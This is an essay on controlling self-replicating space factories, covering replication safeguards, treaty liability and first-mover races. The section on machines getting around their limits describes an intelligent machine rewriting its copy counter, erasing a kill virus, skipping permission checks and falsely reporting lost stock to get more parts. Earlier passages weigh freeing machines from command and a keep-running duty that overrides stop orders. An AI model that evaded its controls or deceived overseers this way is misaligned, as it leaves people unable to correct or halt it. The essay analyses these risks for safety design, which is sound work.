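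The 1980 team listed four ways people and intelligent replicating machines might live together. People could dominate the machines, the machines could dominate people, the two could coexist as separate species, or they could live in symbiosis, each depending on the other. The team found symbiosis the most exciting. They imagined people living inside large habitats that copied themselves whenever they became too full, much as a plant relies on insects to reproduce and feeds them in return. They quoted a fear from 1971 that people might end up as the "household pets" of computers. People can become dependent on machines without any hostile act. The team asked whether the United States could still "unplug" its computers or its pension system, and a settlement that got all its air from an intelligent factory would find it just as hard to switch the factory off.

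If the machines had feelings, switching them off could also be wrong. The team asked whether intelligent, sensitive robots would count as legal persons, which would make them slaves, and noted that modern law, unlike Roman law, does not let parents enslave their children. Machines that surpassed people in intelligence or sensitivity might deserve stronger rights than ours. The team suggested that at some point people might have no right to command the machines and should set them free.

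This conflicts with the team's own conditions for safety. They believed that a robot would need common sense, intelligence and consciousness to protect people reliably, and warned that a robot with consciousness alone could be catastrophic. On that view, the safest machine would also have the strongest claim to freedom. But the team did not show that consciousness was necessary, and an automated factory can keep a furnace off when a person is nearby without being aware of anything. Makers could avoid the conflict by building machines without feelings, though scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine has them.

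## Which technical limits could keep replicating machines safe?

A factory with a badly written goal can do much less harm if it cannot copy itself. Most proposed safeguards therefore limit only the machine's copying. People can withhold something each copy needs, such as a material, a permission or the instructions, or they can build a replication limit into the machine. Withholding something requires contact with Earth, so it works best on the Moon. A built-in limit also works at another star, but nobody there could repair it.

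| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Moon | Mars | Another star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld materials | Unplanned copies | Yes, if people control every source | Yes with computer chips, no with salt | Only as a fixed stock carried from Earth |
| Permission for each copy | Unplanned or faulty copies | Yes | Yes | Adds years or centuries to each generation |
| Broadcast instructions | Unplanned copies, inherited errors | Yes | Partly, because machines must handle surprises alone | Hardly |
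| Central management | Growth beyond the plan, faulty copies | Yes, with people in charge | Yes, with machines in daily charge | Only near the first machine |
| Replication counter | Too many copies or generations | Yes, as a backup | Yes, as a backup | Yes, for small fleets |
| Hunter machines | Copies already out of control | Yes, if people act early | Probably too late | No |

### Materials withheld on purpose

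Designers can make every copy depend on something only people can supply. Ellery and Eiben chose common salt. Their lunar factory would import its sodium and chlorine from Earth, and they call the option of cutting off deliveries the "salt contingency".

Much of the factory's chemistry depends on salt. Two reactions are especially important:

NaCl + HNO₃ → HCl + NaNO₃

2 NaCl + CaCO₃ → Na₂CO₃ + CaCl₂

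Hydrochloric acid (HCl) breaks lunar minerals down into useful compounds such as silica. Calcium chloride (CaCl₂) forms a molten bath in which an electric current separates metals from oxygen. Without salt, the factory could no longer make clear glass, silicone plastics or one type of magnet for its motors.

Lunar soil cannot easily replace these salt deliveries because it contains very little chlorine, typically around 20 grams per tonne in Apollo samples. Sodium is less scarce, at about three kilograms per tonne, so the control depends on chlorine. But NASA's lunar factory would process 4,500 tonnes of soil per copy, which would contain about 90 kilograms of chlorine. A factory that captured and recycled this chlorine might not need deliveries from Earth. It might also use substitutes, such as a second type of magnet in Ellery and Eiben's own scheme that needs no salt.

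Recycling also weakens the safeguard. The factory recovers much of its salt, so if deliveries stopped, new copies would go without, but machines that already had a supply could keep working. If people sent 20 percent more than each copy needed, five deliveries would leave enough for an unplanned copy. Suppliers would therefore have to account for every kilogram, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

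Ellery and Eiben's second switch, the "tunicose contingency", is on the Moon itself. It is named after tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which are scarce in ordinary lunar rock. Ellery and Eiben would mine them from the remains of metal-rich asteroids near the lunar south pole. Whoever controlled the mine could stop supplying the factories. The factories could then no longer make tool steel, or the tungsten cathodes and nickel grids for the vacuum tubes that Ellery proposes instead of chips.

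This switch fails if the factories find another source. Small grains of meteorite metal occur throughout the lunar soil, and a magnet could collect some of the nickel and cobalt. Another country could also open a mine. Ellery and Eiben warn that, even without another source, central supply points would become bottlenecks as the number of factories grew.

Withholding computer chips would be a stronger control than withholding salt or metals. A factory may be able to extract chlorine from soil, but it cannot make modern chips without an entire industry. Engineers would have to deliberately keep the factory unable to make its own chips, even if they learned how to give it that ability.

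Ellery and Eiben rule out the salt contingency on Mars. Martian soil is roughly half a percent chlorine, about 250 times as much as lunar soil, and rovers have found iron meteorites on the surface. Withholding chips could still work, but more slowly. Cargo ships can leave only every 26 months, so each delivery would have to last more than two years. A factory that copied itself every year would have enough chips for two rounds of copying before people could withhold the next delivery.

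Nobody could supply or withhold parts at another star, but a probe could carry a fixed stock of them. Borgue and Hein's partly self-copying probe would work this way. If it carried ten sets of imported parts, the probe and all its descendants could make only ten copies in total, even if their programs went wrong, unless they learned to make the parts themselves. Ten copies could visit several of the nearest stars but could not explore the Galaxy.

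The strictest limit is to allow only one facility to build robots. Ellery and Eiben describe EvoSphere, a concept in which robot designs evolve freely but a single centre builds every robot. Closing the centre would end all reproduction, although existing robots would carry on working. Ellery and Eiben consider central production impractical for their lunar project because it gives up exponential growth, but a base that needs only a few dozen robots would not need such growth.

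### Permission for each copy

A factory could also need permission from Earth before it starts each copy. People would send a digitally signed code that the factory can check but cannot produce, because the secret key stays on Earth. Each code would be valid for only one copy and would expire after a set time. This lock would prevent unplanned copying and give people a chance to inspect each new factory before it made others. It would be separate from any legal permission a government might require.

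Requiring permission to copy is safer than relying on a stop order, because communication can fail. NASA's 1980 team proposed a signal on a special channel that would cut the power to one factory, a group or all of them. The team expected this to be fairly easy, since a factory has a central power supply, whereas every living cell produces its own energy. But a factory with a broken receiver would miss the signal and go on copying itself, while one that needed permission would stop copying.

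Engineers could apply the same principle to the power supply by making it switch off unless it received a new signal every week. Any settlers nearby would then need a separate power supply for their air and heat.

The check can still fail. A damaged circuit might approve every request, or an intruder might steal the secret key. The NASA team asked how engineers could detect false signals and invading software but did not offer a solution. If 512 factories each requested a copy in one year, the people who give permission would have to make about ten decisions a week and might start approving requests without looking closely.

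Waiting for permission from Earth would hardly delay a machine on Mars, because the wait is short compared with the time needed to build a copy. At Proxima Centauri, each request would take 8.5 years. At 100 light years, it would take 200 years, so a probe that needed 500 years to copy itself would need 700 with permission. That is only 40 percent longer, but someone on Earth would have to be ready to answer each new request 700 years after granting the last one.

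### Instructions broadcast from outside

In von Neumann's design, every machine carries the tape that describes it. Ralph Merkle, who co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, proposed in the 1990s that microscopic replicators could instead receive their instructions from a central transmitter. The same method could control a self-replicating factory, which would receive a few instructions at a time, carry them out and discard them. The factory would stop copying itself if the transmitter stopped.

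This method also prevents copying errors from building up, because every machine works from the original instructions. However, a mistake in those instructions would reach every machine at once.

Broadcasting would be practical on the Moon. Sending the 272 billion bits that describe NASA's factory would take less than eight hours at ten million bits a second. If a rock jammed a drill, people could change the next instruction within seconds. A factory on Mars would need its own software to deal with the jam, and the more skills it stored on board, the less it would depend on the transmitter.

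The safeguard would fail if a machine recorded the broadcast. The full description fits on an ordinary memory card, so designers would have to make sure the machines had too little memory to store it. Ellery proposes memory made of small magnetic rings, like those in the Apollo computers, which resist radiation and which a lunar factory might be able to make. He gives its density as about a million bits per cubic metre, so the description of NASA's factory would fill 272,000 cubic metres, more than 100 Olympic swimming pools. A machine could hardly store that in secret. The same bulk would make this memory impractical for a complex factory that had to carry its own instructions.

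Sending the description once to another star, over a link from Earth of 1,000 bits a second, would take more than eight years. The makers could send a transmitter with the probes, but it would have to store all the instructions and would itself be beyond anyone's control.

### The 1982 model for managing replicating factories

The safeguards above control individual copies. A large industry would also need to coordinate its factories and decide when to stop building more. The NASA engineer von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, divided this work among three control systems:

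- The autonomous system regulates the inside of the factory. It compares sensor readings with a stored model of normal operation and corrects any differences.
- The external system responds to the surroundings with stored programs and ignores signals below a set threshold. It normally also runs production and copying.
- The intelligent system is optional. It reasons about situations that the stored programs do not cover.

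The model applies to a single factory, to a field of identical factories, and to a larger field in which different groups make different products. Each level has autonomous and external systems, but only the highest level may have an intelligent system. The intelligent system has no access to the autonomous systems and can only coordinate and amplify the work of the external ones.

In von Tiesenhausen's model, the managers of a field of factories track the number of factories, stop growth at the planned capacity and reprogram any factory that has copying errors. They also control the central power supply. The first factory keeps the supervisory program and gives its copies only the programs they need for their own work, so an ordinary copy would lack the plan for founding a new field. Once a factory has made all its copies, it can dismantle its copying equipment and reuse the parts.

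These limits have gaps. A factory could convert some of its production machinery back into copying equipment, an option von Tiesenhausen considers useful if more growth is needed. A fault in the first factory's supervisory program could change the growth plan for the whole field. The barrier around the intelligent system is also weak for copying, where it matters most, because the intelligent system is allowed to influence the external system, which does the copying. The external system can also add what it learns from experience to its fixed program, so its behaviour could drift.

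Von Tiesenhausen designed the model mainly to keep factories running. He writes that the duty to keep a single factory fully functional "nominally overrides any other". Taken literally, it would override even the duty to obey a stop order. He does not specify where and how people should intervene. On the Moon, people could run the supervisory level themselves. On Mars, they could approve the growth plan and leave daily control to machines. At another star, the first machine would be the only supervisor, and copies that flew on to other stars would soon be out of its reach.

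### A counter that runs out

A built-in counter needs no contact with Earth. Ellery modelled his on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time most human cells divide. These cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, which biologists call the Hayflick limit.

In the machine, a row of blank memory cells at the end of the program acts as the telomere. Copying takes four steps:

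1. The parent physically removes one blank cell from its own row.
2. A second counter controls how many copies the parent makes in this round, normally two.
3. The parent builds empty memory for the offspring, with a row of blank cells as short as its own has become.
4. The parent copies the program into the offspring's memory.

A machine with no blank cells left cannot copy itself because it cannot carry out the first step. Ellery explained to Universe Today that the row of blank cells contains no instructions, so losing one does not damage the program. He prefers removing cells physically to storing a number in software because removal is more robust.

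Suppose the first machine has ten blank cells and every machine stops for good after making two copies. The total is:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 machines

The limit on offspring matters as much as the limit on generations. If each machine makes k copies, the total after ten generations is:

1 + k + k² + … + k¹⁰

This gives 2,047 machines for two copies each, 88,573 for three and about 11 billion for ten. A generation limit alone does not cap the total, because it does not limit how many copies each machine can make. Even if none of its copies could reproduce, the first machine could keep making more until it wore out or ran out of materials.

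Ellery's design partly solves this by shortening the parent's row as well as the offspring's, so the parent eventually runs out of cells too. The total number of copies then depends on how many the parent makes for each cell removed.

| Rule, starting with ten blank cells | Largest total |
|---|---|
| Each machine makes two copies and stops for good | 2,047 |
| Each machine makes one copy for every cell it removes | 1,024 |
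| Each machine makes two copies for every cell it removes | 59,049 |
| Only the offspring's row gets shorter, and parents have no limit | None |

Ellery uses the third rule, which gives roughly 1.5 million machines with 13 cells. Freitas and Merkle give a smaller example of the difference. If one machine starts the process and each parent makes two copies per round, there are nine machines after two rounds if the parents keep copying, but only seven if every parent stops after its first round.

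### Why Ellery compares the danger to cancer

The second counter is the weak point in Ellery's design. If it fails, a parent can make any number of copies without removing another blank cell. A hardware fault in one machine makes it produce too many offspring, but the limits still work in each of them. If the fault is in the copied program, all the descendants inherit it and the total number of machines has no cap.

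Ellery compares this to cancer. The cells in 85 to 90 percent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres and lets them keep dividing. He concludes that counting mechanisms are "vulnerable to cancerous runaway".

A design without the second counter would be safer. Ellery considers the row of blank cells reliable by itself if a parent makes only one copy per generation. Reaching 1.5 million machines would then take 20 or 21 generations instead of 13. This is slower if a machine can build two copies in the time it takes to build one. If it builds them one after the other, the 13 generations take 26 building periods, while the simpler design takes at most 21.

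As a final layer, Ellery would store a computer virus in the machine's memory. If the parent started a third copy in one round, the virus would activate and disable the neural networks that control the machine. It could set the strength of every connection to zero, so that the machine prints control circuits with broken links. Thin metal whiskers might grow across the gaps, however, so Ellery also suggests changing the networks to make them only output their own connection strengths and no longer do useful work.

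The second counter triggers the virus, so if that counter stopped counting, the virus would not activate when needed. A separate sensor could solve this, for example by detecting each new machine as it leaves the assembly area.

### What happens after 36 generations

A fleet large enough for the Galaxy would severely test even an excellent counter. With two copies per machine, 36 generations give 2³⁷ − 1, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ machines. If the counter wrongly allowed extra copying once in a billion copies, the expected number of failures would be:

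1.37 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 137

Any one of these failures could start a line of machines with no limit on copying. About half of the failures would occur in the last generation, when the machines were spread across the Galaxy. The same counter would be very safe in the ten-generation project, where the chance of any failure among 2,047 machines is about one in 490,000. To reduce the chance of any failure in the large fleet to 1 percent, the counter would have to fail less than once in about 14 trillion copies.

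Engineers can make dangerous failures less likely by designing the machines so that most faults stop the copying. For example, the copier could start only when a removed blank cell completed its electrical circuit. If the mechanism jammed, a healthy line of machines would end early, but this loss would not be dangerous.

Ellery and Eiben would protect the generation limit with the error correction described earlier. They also suggest that engineers might write the instructions so that any error leaves a machine unable to reproduce, which they compare to a mule, healthy but normally sterile. Nobody has shown how to do this for a complex factory, where many small errors in the instructions would not affect copying.

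### Crowding limits and hunters

The NASA team also proposed limits that depend on how many machines are nearby. When an area became crowded, the machines could stop copying themselves, switch off or report to a central site for dismantling. These limits would work without a message from Earth, even at another star. But machines that kept moving to empty ground would never trigger them.

The team feared that a large population of replicating machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes might be almost impossible to control. It suggested sending hunter machines to dismantle them, and argued that a steady supply of hunters could overcome exponential growth if they dismantled the machines much faster than the machines copied themselves.

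Stopping runaway machines with hunters depends on acting early. Suppose people deliver ten hunters a year, each hunter dismantles 20 runaway machines a year, and the runaway machines double in number annually. If there are 100 runaway machines at the start, they grow to 200 in the first year and the hunters remove them all. If there are 1,000, the number rises to 1,800, 3,200 and 5,800 over the next three years, even though more hunters arrive each year.

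Machines sent to hunt runaway replicators could reach the Moon within days of launch. On Mars, the same replicators could multiply 4.5-fold while people waited 26 months for the next efficient flight, and would keep multiplying during the journey. The hunters would also need strict controls, including a way to distinguish unwanted machines from a settlement's equipment.

### Machines that can get around their limits

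A safeguard that stops random faults may fail against an intelligent machine that looks for a way around it. The NASA team thought a machine would need certain abilities to disable an off switch, such as inspecting and rebuilding itself. Those abilities would also help it defeat many other limits.

Ellery's counter is especially vulnerable. The parent makes the blank cells for its offspring, so it has the equipment and materials to make a longer row, and only its program makes it build a shorter one. If more copies served its goal and it could rewrite that program, it could give its offspring 1,000 cells. It could also find and erase the stored virus. The NASA team doubted that spreading a protected function throughout the machine would prevent such tampering.

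Permission codes are harder to defeat because a machine cannot easily forge the signature, but it could build offspring that do not check for one. Withheld materials offer the best protection because a machine cannot make a computer chip by rewriting its program. It would have to find a substitute, save up supplies or deceive people into sending more, for example by reporting that an accident had destroyed its stock. People could send someone to check such a report on the Moon, but on Mars they would have to rely on instruments that the machine might have altered.

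Ellery and Eiben doubt that engineers could fully control a machine that learns or evolves. They consider partial control more dangerous than none because it "offers an illusion of control where there is none". This is a good reason not to rely on partial safeguards, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. A limit that an intelligent machine could defeat in five years might give people on the Moon enough time to notice and cut the power.

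### Whether safeguards fail together

Ellery and Eiben recommend several layers of protection, like a navy's air defences, where an attacker who gets past the fighter aircraft still faces missiles and guns. Extra layers can greatly reduce the risk if they fail independently. Two such counters that each fail once in a billion copies would both fail only once in 10¹⁸ copies. The chance of a double failure anywhere in the 36-generation fleet would then be about one in seven million.

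A shared cause can remove most of that benefit. Suppose that one in every 1,000 failures of the first counter also disables the second, perhaps because the same burst of radiation hits both. The expected number of double failures in the fleet becomes:

1.37 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.14

The chance of at least one is then about 13 percent. Reducing this risk requires counters that don't share a cause of failure, because a third counter in the same box might fail for the same reason as the others.

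Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they rely on different things. A chip shipment depends on a rocket and a warehouse, a permission code on a secret key, and a blank cell on a mechanism in the machine. But all three could still fail together if one office approved the shipments, kept the key and wrote the program for the counter. An intelligent machine could also make several fail at once by attacking every safeguard it could find.

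### A staged order of use

The 1980 team recommended starting with a simple laboratory demonstration and moving gradually to more capable systems. It wanted NASA to plan a first mission close to Earth, to keep costs down and let people intervene. It preferred the Moon to an orbiting factory because engineers have more experience of building on solid ground. The team also expected partial closure, in which the machines still need some imported parts, to be more practical at first. This suits a cautious approach, because dependence on imported parts is also the best safeguard.

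A staged programme based on this advice could require specific evidence before each step:

| Step | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Copying from supplied parts in a laboratory on Earth | Ordinary safety tests |
| One lunar factory that makes products but no copies | Engineers have disabled each safeguard in turn, and the others have still stopped the copying |
| One copy on the Moon, with imported chips | The factory has run for a year with every imported part accounted for |
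| Several generations on the Moon, with permission for each copy | Inspectors have taken the first copy apart and can explain every difference from the design |
| Copying on Mars, with imported chips | The lunar factories have stopped on command in repeated tests, including tests with long delays and broken receivers |
| Full closure on the Moon | The remaining safeguards have stopped copying even when the factories had all the parts they needed |
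| Copying at another star | The failure rate is low enough for the planned number of copies |

Full closure should come late because it permanently removes the need for imports, which is the safeguard that is hardest to defeat. People could also decide never to allow full closure, since a factory that imports a few percent of its mass can still grow into a large industry.

The evidence for the last step would be the hardest to obtain. If a safeguard works N times without failing, people can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N. A lunar programme that made 1,023 copies without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below about one in 340. A rate of one in 340 would mean about 400 million failures in the 36-generation fleet. Engineers could test a small counter billions of times in a laboratory, but not billions of complete probes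 after centuries of radiation. A first probe with a fixed stock of imported parts would need much less evidence, because its limit would not depend on a counter.

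## Who could authorise, supervise or forbid such machines?

No space treaty mentions machines that copy themselves. The basic rules come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds more than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, so a company with a lunar factory could not operate outside the law. But several of the rules apply to objects launched from Earth, so they may not cover a copy made on the Moon from lunar rock.

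### One copy too many

Suppose a company lands a 100-tonne factory on the Moon. Its government has licensed it to make solar panels, and the licence does not mention the factory copying itself. A year later, pictures from orbit show a second factory beside the first. The company explains that its software calculated that building a copy was the quickest way to fill the order.

The company's government is responsible. Under Article VI, reprinted in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This duty covers activities, so it applies even if nobody launched the copy and a program decided to build it. The treaty does not specify how close the supervision must be. If a factory can copy itself in a year, a government that reads one report a year may learn of the copy only when it is finished.

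It is less clear who pays for damage. Suppose an excavator from the second factory cuts the power cable of another country's base. Article VII, which SpaceNews reprints, applies to a country that "launches or procures the launching of an object", and also to one that provides the launch site. According to Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, such a country is liable for damage by "such object or its component parts". Nobody launched the second factory, but the injured country could still make a case:

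- If the copy contains chips from Earth, those chips are parts that somebody launched. This argument would fail against a factory that made all its own parts.
- The original factory, which somebody did launch, led to the damage by building the copy.
- Article VIII, on ownership, counts objects "constructed on a celestial body" among objects launched into space. Its authors were probably thinking of stations assembled from imported parts, though.

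No court has ruled on these arguments, and they would weaken with each generation of copies.

The injured country would also have to prove fault. Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation* explains that the Liability Convention of 1972 makes launching countries liable for all damage on Earth, but for damage in space only if they are at fault. A licence that banned copying would make fault easier to prove. This licence did not mention copying, so the company could argue that it had broken no rule.

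In Engelsberg Ideas' *Space and AI*, the philosopher Nayef Al-Rodhan asks whether the launching state, the software developer or the private operator would be responsible if an AI-controlled spacecraft caused a collision. The treaties settle part of this, because the injured country claims against another government rather than a programmer. That government's own law determines how much it can recover from the company or the developer.

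It is also unclear which country would control the copy. *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* explains that the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, but registration also applies to launched objects, which may not include a copy built in space. If the company sold the copy to a foreign buyer, two governments might claim the right to switch it off, or neither might accept the duty to do so. A licence could close much of this gap by treating every descendant as part of the original factory and requiring the company to register each one.

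Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid harmful contamination. Space agencies have applied this mainly to microbes, and nobody has established whether unwanted machines or heaps of mining waste would count as contamination. The article also lets a country request consultations if it expects another's plans to interfere with its own activities. Diplomats added this clause after Project West Ford, in which the United States released hundreds of millions of tiny copper wires into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. The clause doesn't let a country veto another's plans, and it helps little if a machine makes a copy of itself that nobody planned.

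Article II forbids countries from claiming territory in space. UNOOSA, the United Nations space office, notes that this includes claims "by means of use or occupation". The second factory therefore gives nobody ownership of the ground beneath it. But the treaty does not require the factory to be moved, and no one else can build on the same spot while it is there.

If a company's factory built a copy of itself from lunar rock, the company would probably own the copy. Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* explains that a 2015 US law lets a company own what it mines from an asteroid, but not the asteroid itself. The law also covers lunar material, so ownership of the copy would be better established than liability for it.

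### Who issues the licences

Several American agencies share supervision. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and reviews what is on board. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio frequencies, and *Space governance problem profile* calls it the country's main space regulator. Neither has clear authority over what a factory does after it lands. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising new kinds of space activity that existing rules do not clearly cover. The order was meant to help companies get approval faster. That goal is compatible with strict limits on copying but does not create them.

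The same profile predicts that the FCC will require satellite operators to post large bonds or buy insurance against the risk of debris. A licensing agency could require a similar bond for a lunar factory and keep the money if an unlicensed copy of the factory appeared.

Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan also have laws that require a permit for space mining. A company could therefore look for the country with the easiest rules, as shipowners do when they register their vessels in lenient countries. The country that provides the launch site shares the liability, so it has its own reason to check the licence.

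The Artemis Accords deal with the Moon more directly. The United States and seven partners signed these non-binding principles in 2020, and more than 50 countries had joined by 2025, but not Russia or China. The signatories agree that mining is not in itself a claim to territory. They also plan temporary "safety zones", in which operators notify one another of their work to avoid interference. The zones can change as the work changes, so the operator of a factory that kept copying itself could justify an ever larger zone unless other countries objected.

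At the United Nations, a working group on space resources circulated draft principles in 2025 and is due to finish in 2027. The principles would be recommendations, and they concern mining, not machines that copy themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, still consider this an important moment. They expect major new agreements on space by around 2027 and note that the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years with little change. Rules written for today's small mining plans could therefore still apply when factories can copy themselves.

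### Why a head start matters

MacAskill and Moorhouse, philosophers who study how AI could speed up technological progress, worry that a country with a brief lead in space could make it permanent. Their historical example is Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. In space, they argue, one country or company could dominate the others without fighting them or even making them poorer, because it would own nearly all the new industry.

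A simple calculation shows how copying creates this danger. Suppose two companies compete for the same lunar sites, and their factories keep doubling until the sites run out. If they start together, each gets half. If one starts t doublings earlier, its share is:

2ᵗ ÷ (2ᵗ + 1)

| Head start | Leader's share if factories double yearly | Leader's share if factories double monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 67% |
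| 1 year | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 years | 89% | Almost 100% |

In such a race, a company that stops for a year to inspect its first copy ends up with a third of the sites instead of half, even if it finds nothing wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a race to the bottom, in which reckless competitors get ahead and careful ones lower their standards to keep up.

Imported parts make the race less severe. With the 96 percent closure and 100 tonnes of yearly deliveries described earlier, a factory that started ten years ago would have grown to 157 factories, and one that started nine years ago to 132. The leader would have 54 percent of the total, compared with 67 percent under full closure. A government that allows only partial closure therefore gives companies less reason to rush. Companies would then compete over rockets, because the advantage would go to whoever could deliver the most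 parts.

Being first does not always bring lasting control. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 but never dominated Earth's orbit. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, complain that military planners often assume a first-mover advantage without explaining what they mean by it. In a paper summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse say a first mover could shut out rivals by occupying scarce assets, such as the best lunar sites, or by using force, such as shooting down rockets at launch. They estimate about an 85 percent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5 percent chance that it gives a decisive strategic advantage. These figures are judgements, but even a 5 percent risk of one country dominating all the others is a strong reason for early rules.

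Governments may have a motive to make the race worse. Davies, Francois and Polanco (2024), in *Space Pirates, or, Subsidizing Industrial Sabotage in Outer Space*, ask why governments pay for research that would help their companies seize resources from others, even though the governments are liable for the damage. Their economic model suggests that a country whose companies are more dangerous can demand better terms in an agreement to outlaw such conflict. By the same logic, a government might fund self-copying factories partly to gain influence over any treaty that limits them.

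An agreement to share resources is easier to reach before anyone knows who will win, because an obvious winner has little reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a guaranteed 20 percent of future resources is worth more to most countries than a 20 percent chance of getting everything.

Proposed rules range from a ban on using space resources to a requirement for UN approval. Some could apply only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. The trigger would need a careful definition, because the satellite business alone already amounts to roughly half a percent. Countries would also have to agree on the rules and prepare to enforce them before the trigger was reached, because an industry that doubled every year would grow from 1 percent of Earth's economy to the same size in less than seven years.

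### Does settlement itself make conflict more likely?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney wants people to give up large-scale space settlement, at least for the foreseeable future. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that it belongs on "the list of megathreats". *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) summarises his reasons. Settlement could cause wars, turn natural hazards into weapons, weaken restraints on dangerous technology and make tyranny easier. It could also split humanity into groups that regard one another as alien, and create dangers nobody has yet imagined.

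Asteroids are the clearest example of a natural hazard that could become a weapon, because equipment that can push one away from Earth could also push one towards it. Gottlieb replies to Deudney that defences spread across the Solar System would intercept more natural asteroids, so the total risk might still fall. Deudney has the stronger case, at least for the largest impacts. By a common estimate, the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity is about one in 100 million per year. Even perfect protection could remove only that much risk, so a slightly larger chance of a deliberate strike would outweigh the benefit.

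Deudney also expects settlers to drop restraints that people accept on Earth, for example on developing superintelligent AI. Gottlieb finds this a strange example, since a hostile superintelligence would threaten settlers wherever they lived, and they would know it. However, his reply does not work for self-replicating factories. A runaway factory on the Moon would threaten Earth much less than one in a populated region, so governments might well permit factories there that they would forbid on Earth.

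The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many species with different bodies, minds and beliefs. These species would be too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Each would fear attack by the others, which would lead to what the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a war of all against all, with enormous suffering.

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejects nearly every step of this. Four of his objections are especially relevant:

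- People inherited aggression from natural selection, and beings that no longer evolve that way need not share it.
- Torres treats a colony on Mars, where messages take minutes, like one in another galaxy, where they take millions of years.
- War between stars would make little sense. Defenders would have an overwhelming advantage, and an attacker could find billions of undefended stars instead.
- People on Earth will also become more diverse. If diversity leads to war, Torres's argument would justify suppressing it at home, which Ćirković finds repugnant.

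The objection about aggression is weak for self-replicating machines, because copying errors could subject them to natural selection too. Ćirković himself describes selection by competition, and possibly by force, when he says that a machine devoted to building spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips and then spread its values through the universe.

Torres's point about distance is much stronger. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together if messages take up to about three months to arrive. Messages reach Mars well within that limit, but they would take more than four years to reach Proxima Centauri. The argument therefore gives little reason to fear a colony on Mars, but it raises a real problem for settlements around other stars.

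The strong defences that Ćirković cites in reply to the danger of war make conquest between star systems less likely, but they also protect a cruel government from anyone who wants to stop it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, by Delaney and Taylor, points out that if one settled system began to cause suffering on a vast scale, its neighbours might be unable to intervene. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that strong defences could let the first settlers keep their star systems indefinitely.

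The remaining disagreement is partly about values. Gottlieb imagines 10 billion people living on Earth much as they do today, 2 billion on Venus with chronic breathing problems and 500,000 on Mars in even worse health. He thinks this future is better than one without the settlers, as long as their lives are still worth living. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness could disagree. Gottlieb leans towards settlement but says he is not especially confident.

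### Three possible policies

Governments could ban full replication, permit copying under inspection, or leave the decisions to developers. A rule is of little use if nobody can detect violations, and how easily they can be detected depends on where the machines are.

| Policy | Detecting a breach on the Moon | Detecting a breach on Mars | Detecting a breach at another star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on full replication | Likely, by comparing growth with deliveries | Likely, but later, because parts arrive in large batches | Too late to stop it |
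| Permission with inspection and limits | Extra copies from orbit, disabled limits by inspection | Extra copies from orbit, disabled limits only if the data are honest | Only before launch |
| Reliance on developers | Extra copies from orbit, everything else only if the company reports it | The same, with less chance of an independent check | Only if the probe reports it |

A ban on full replication would let factories make most of their own parts but require them to import some from Earth. Inspectors could test compliance by comparing a company's imports with the number of factories it built. Suppose a company with no parts saved from earlier years received 100 tonnes of parts in a year and built 40 factories of 100 tonnes each. It would have used an average of at most 2.5 tonnes of imports per factory, so closure, the share of a factory's mass made locally, would average at least 97.5 percent.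 If a new factory appeared without any imports, the company would have to explain how it was built.

A factory 120 metres across would be easy to see, since cameras in lunar orbit can already show details about half a metre wide. They could not show a chip laboratory inside a building or a design stored on a computer. A company could therefore develop full replication undetected until it built a copy. Detecting a copy on the Moon at that point would probably still leave time to act. A copy on Mars might go unnoticed for longer, because the planet has far more ground to watch and few cameras in orbit.

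Ellery doubts that people would voluntarily give up self-replicating machines, because he considers their economic value too high. He therefore wants engineers to concentrate on controlling them. His argument is strongest against a ban on all copying. A ban covering only the last few percent of each copy would cost much less, because only that small part would have to be imported. But the temptation to break the ban would grow with the industry.

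Both sides have some historical support. A ban on mining in Antarctica has held since the 1990s, although nobody has shown that mining there would be profitable. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. A ban on full replication would be easier to check than one on biological weapons, because a lunar factory is too large to hide in an ordinary laboratory.

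A licence could fix the number of copies, require a built-in replication limit and make the company account for every imported part. Pictures from orbit would reveal an extra factory, but someone would have to examine the machine or its software to check that its replication counter still worked.

The Outer Space Treaty is a starting point for supervising such machines, although Orbital Radar notes that the treaty has no inspectors, no court and no penalties beyond diplomatic consequences. Article XII opens stations and equipment on the Moon to visitors from other countries, if they give notice and allow visits in return. A new agreement could extend this access to software and delivery records. It could begin without every country, because only five had landed a spacecraft softly on the Moon by 2025. If those five refused to carry parts for unlicensed copies, a company would have almost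 no other way to get those parts.

Competition between countries could still undermine licensing. If one government required a year of inspections and another required none, the first government's companies would fall one doubling behind. The launching countries would therefore have to agree on a common waiting period that delayed all their companies equally.

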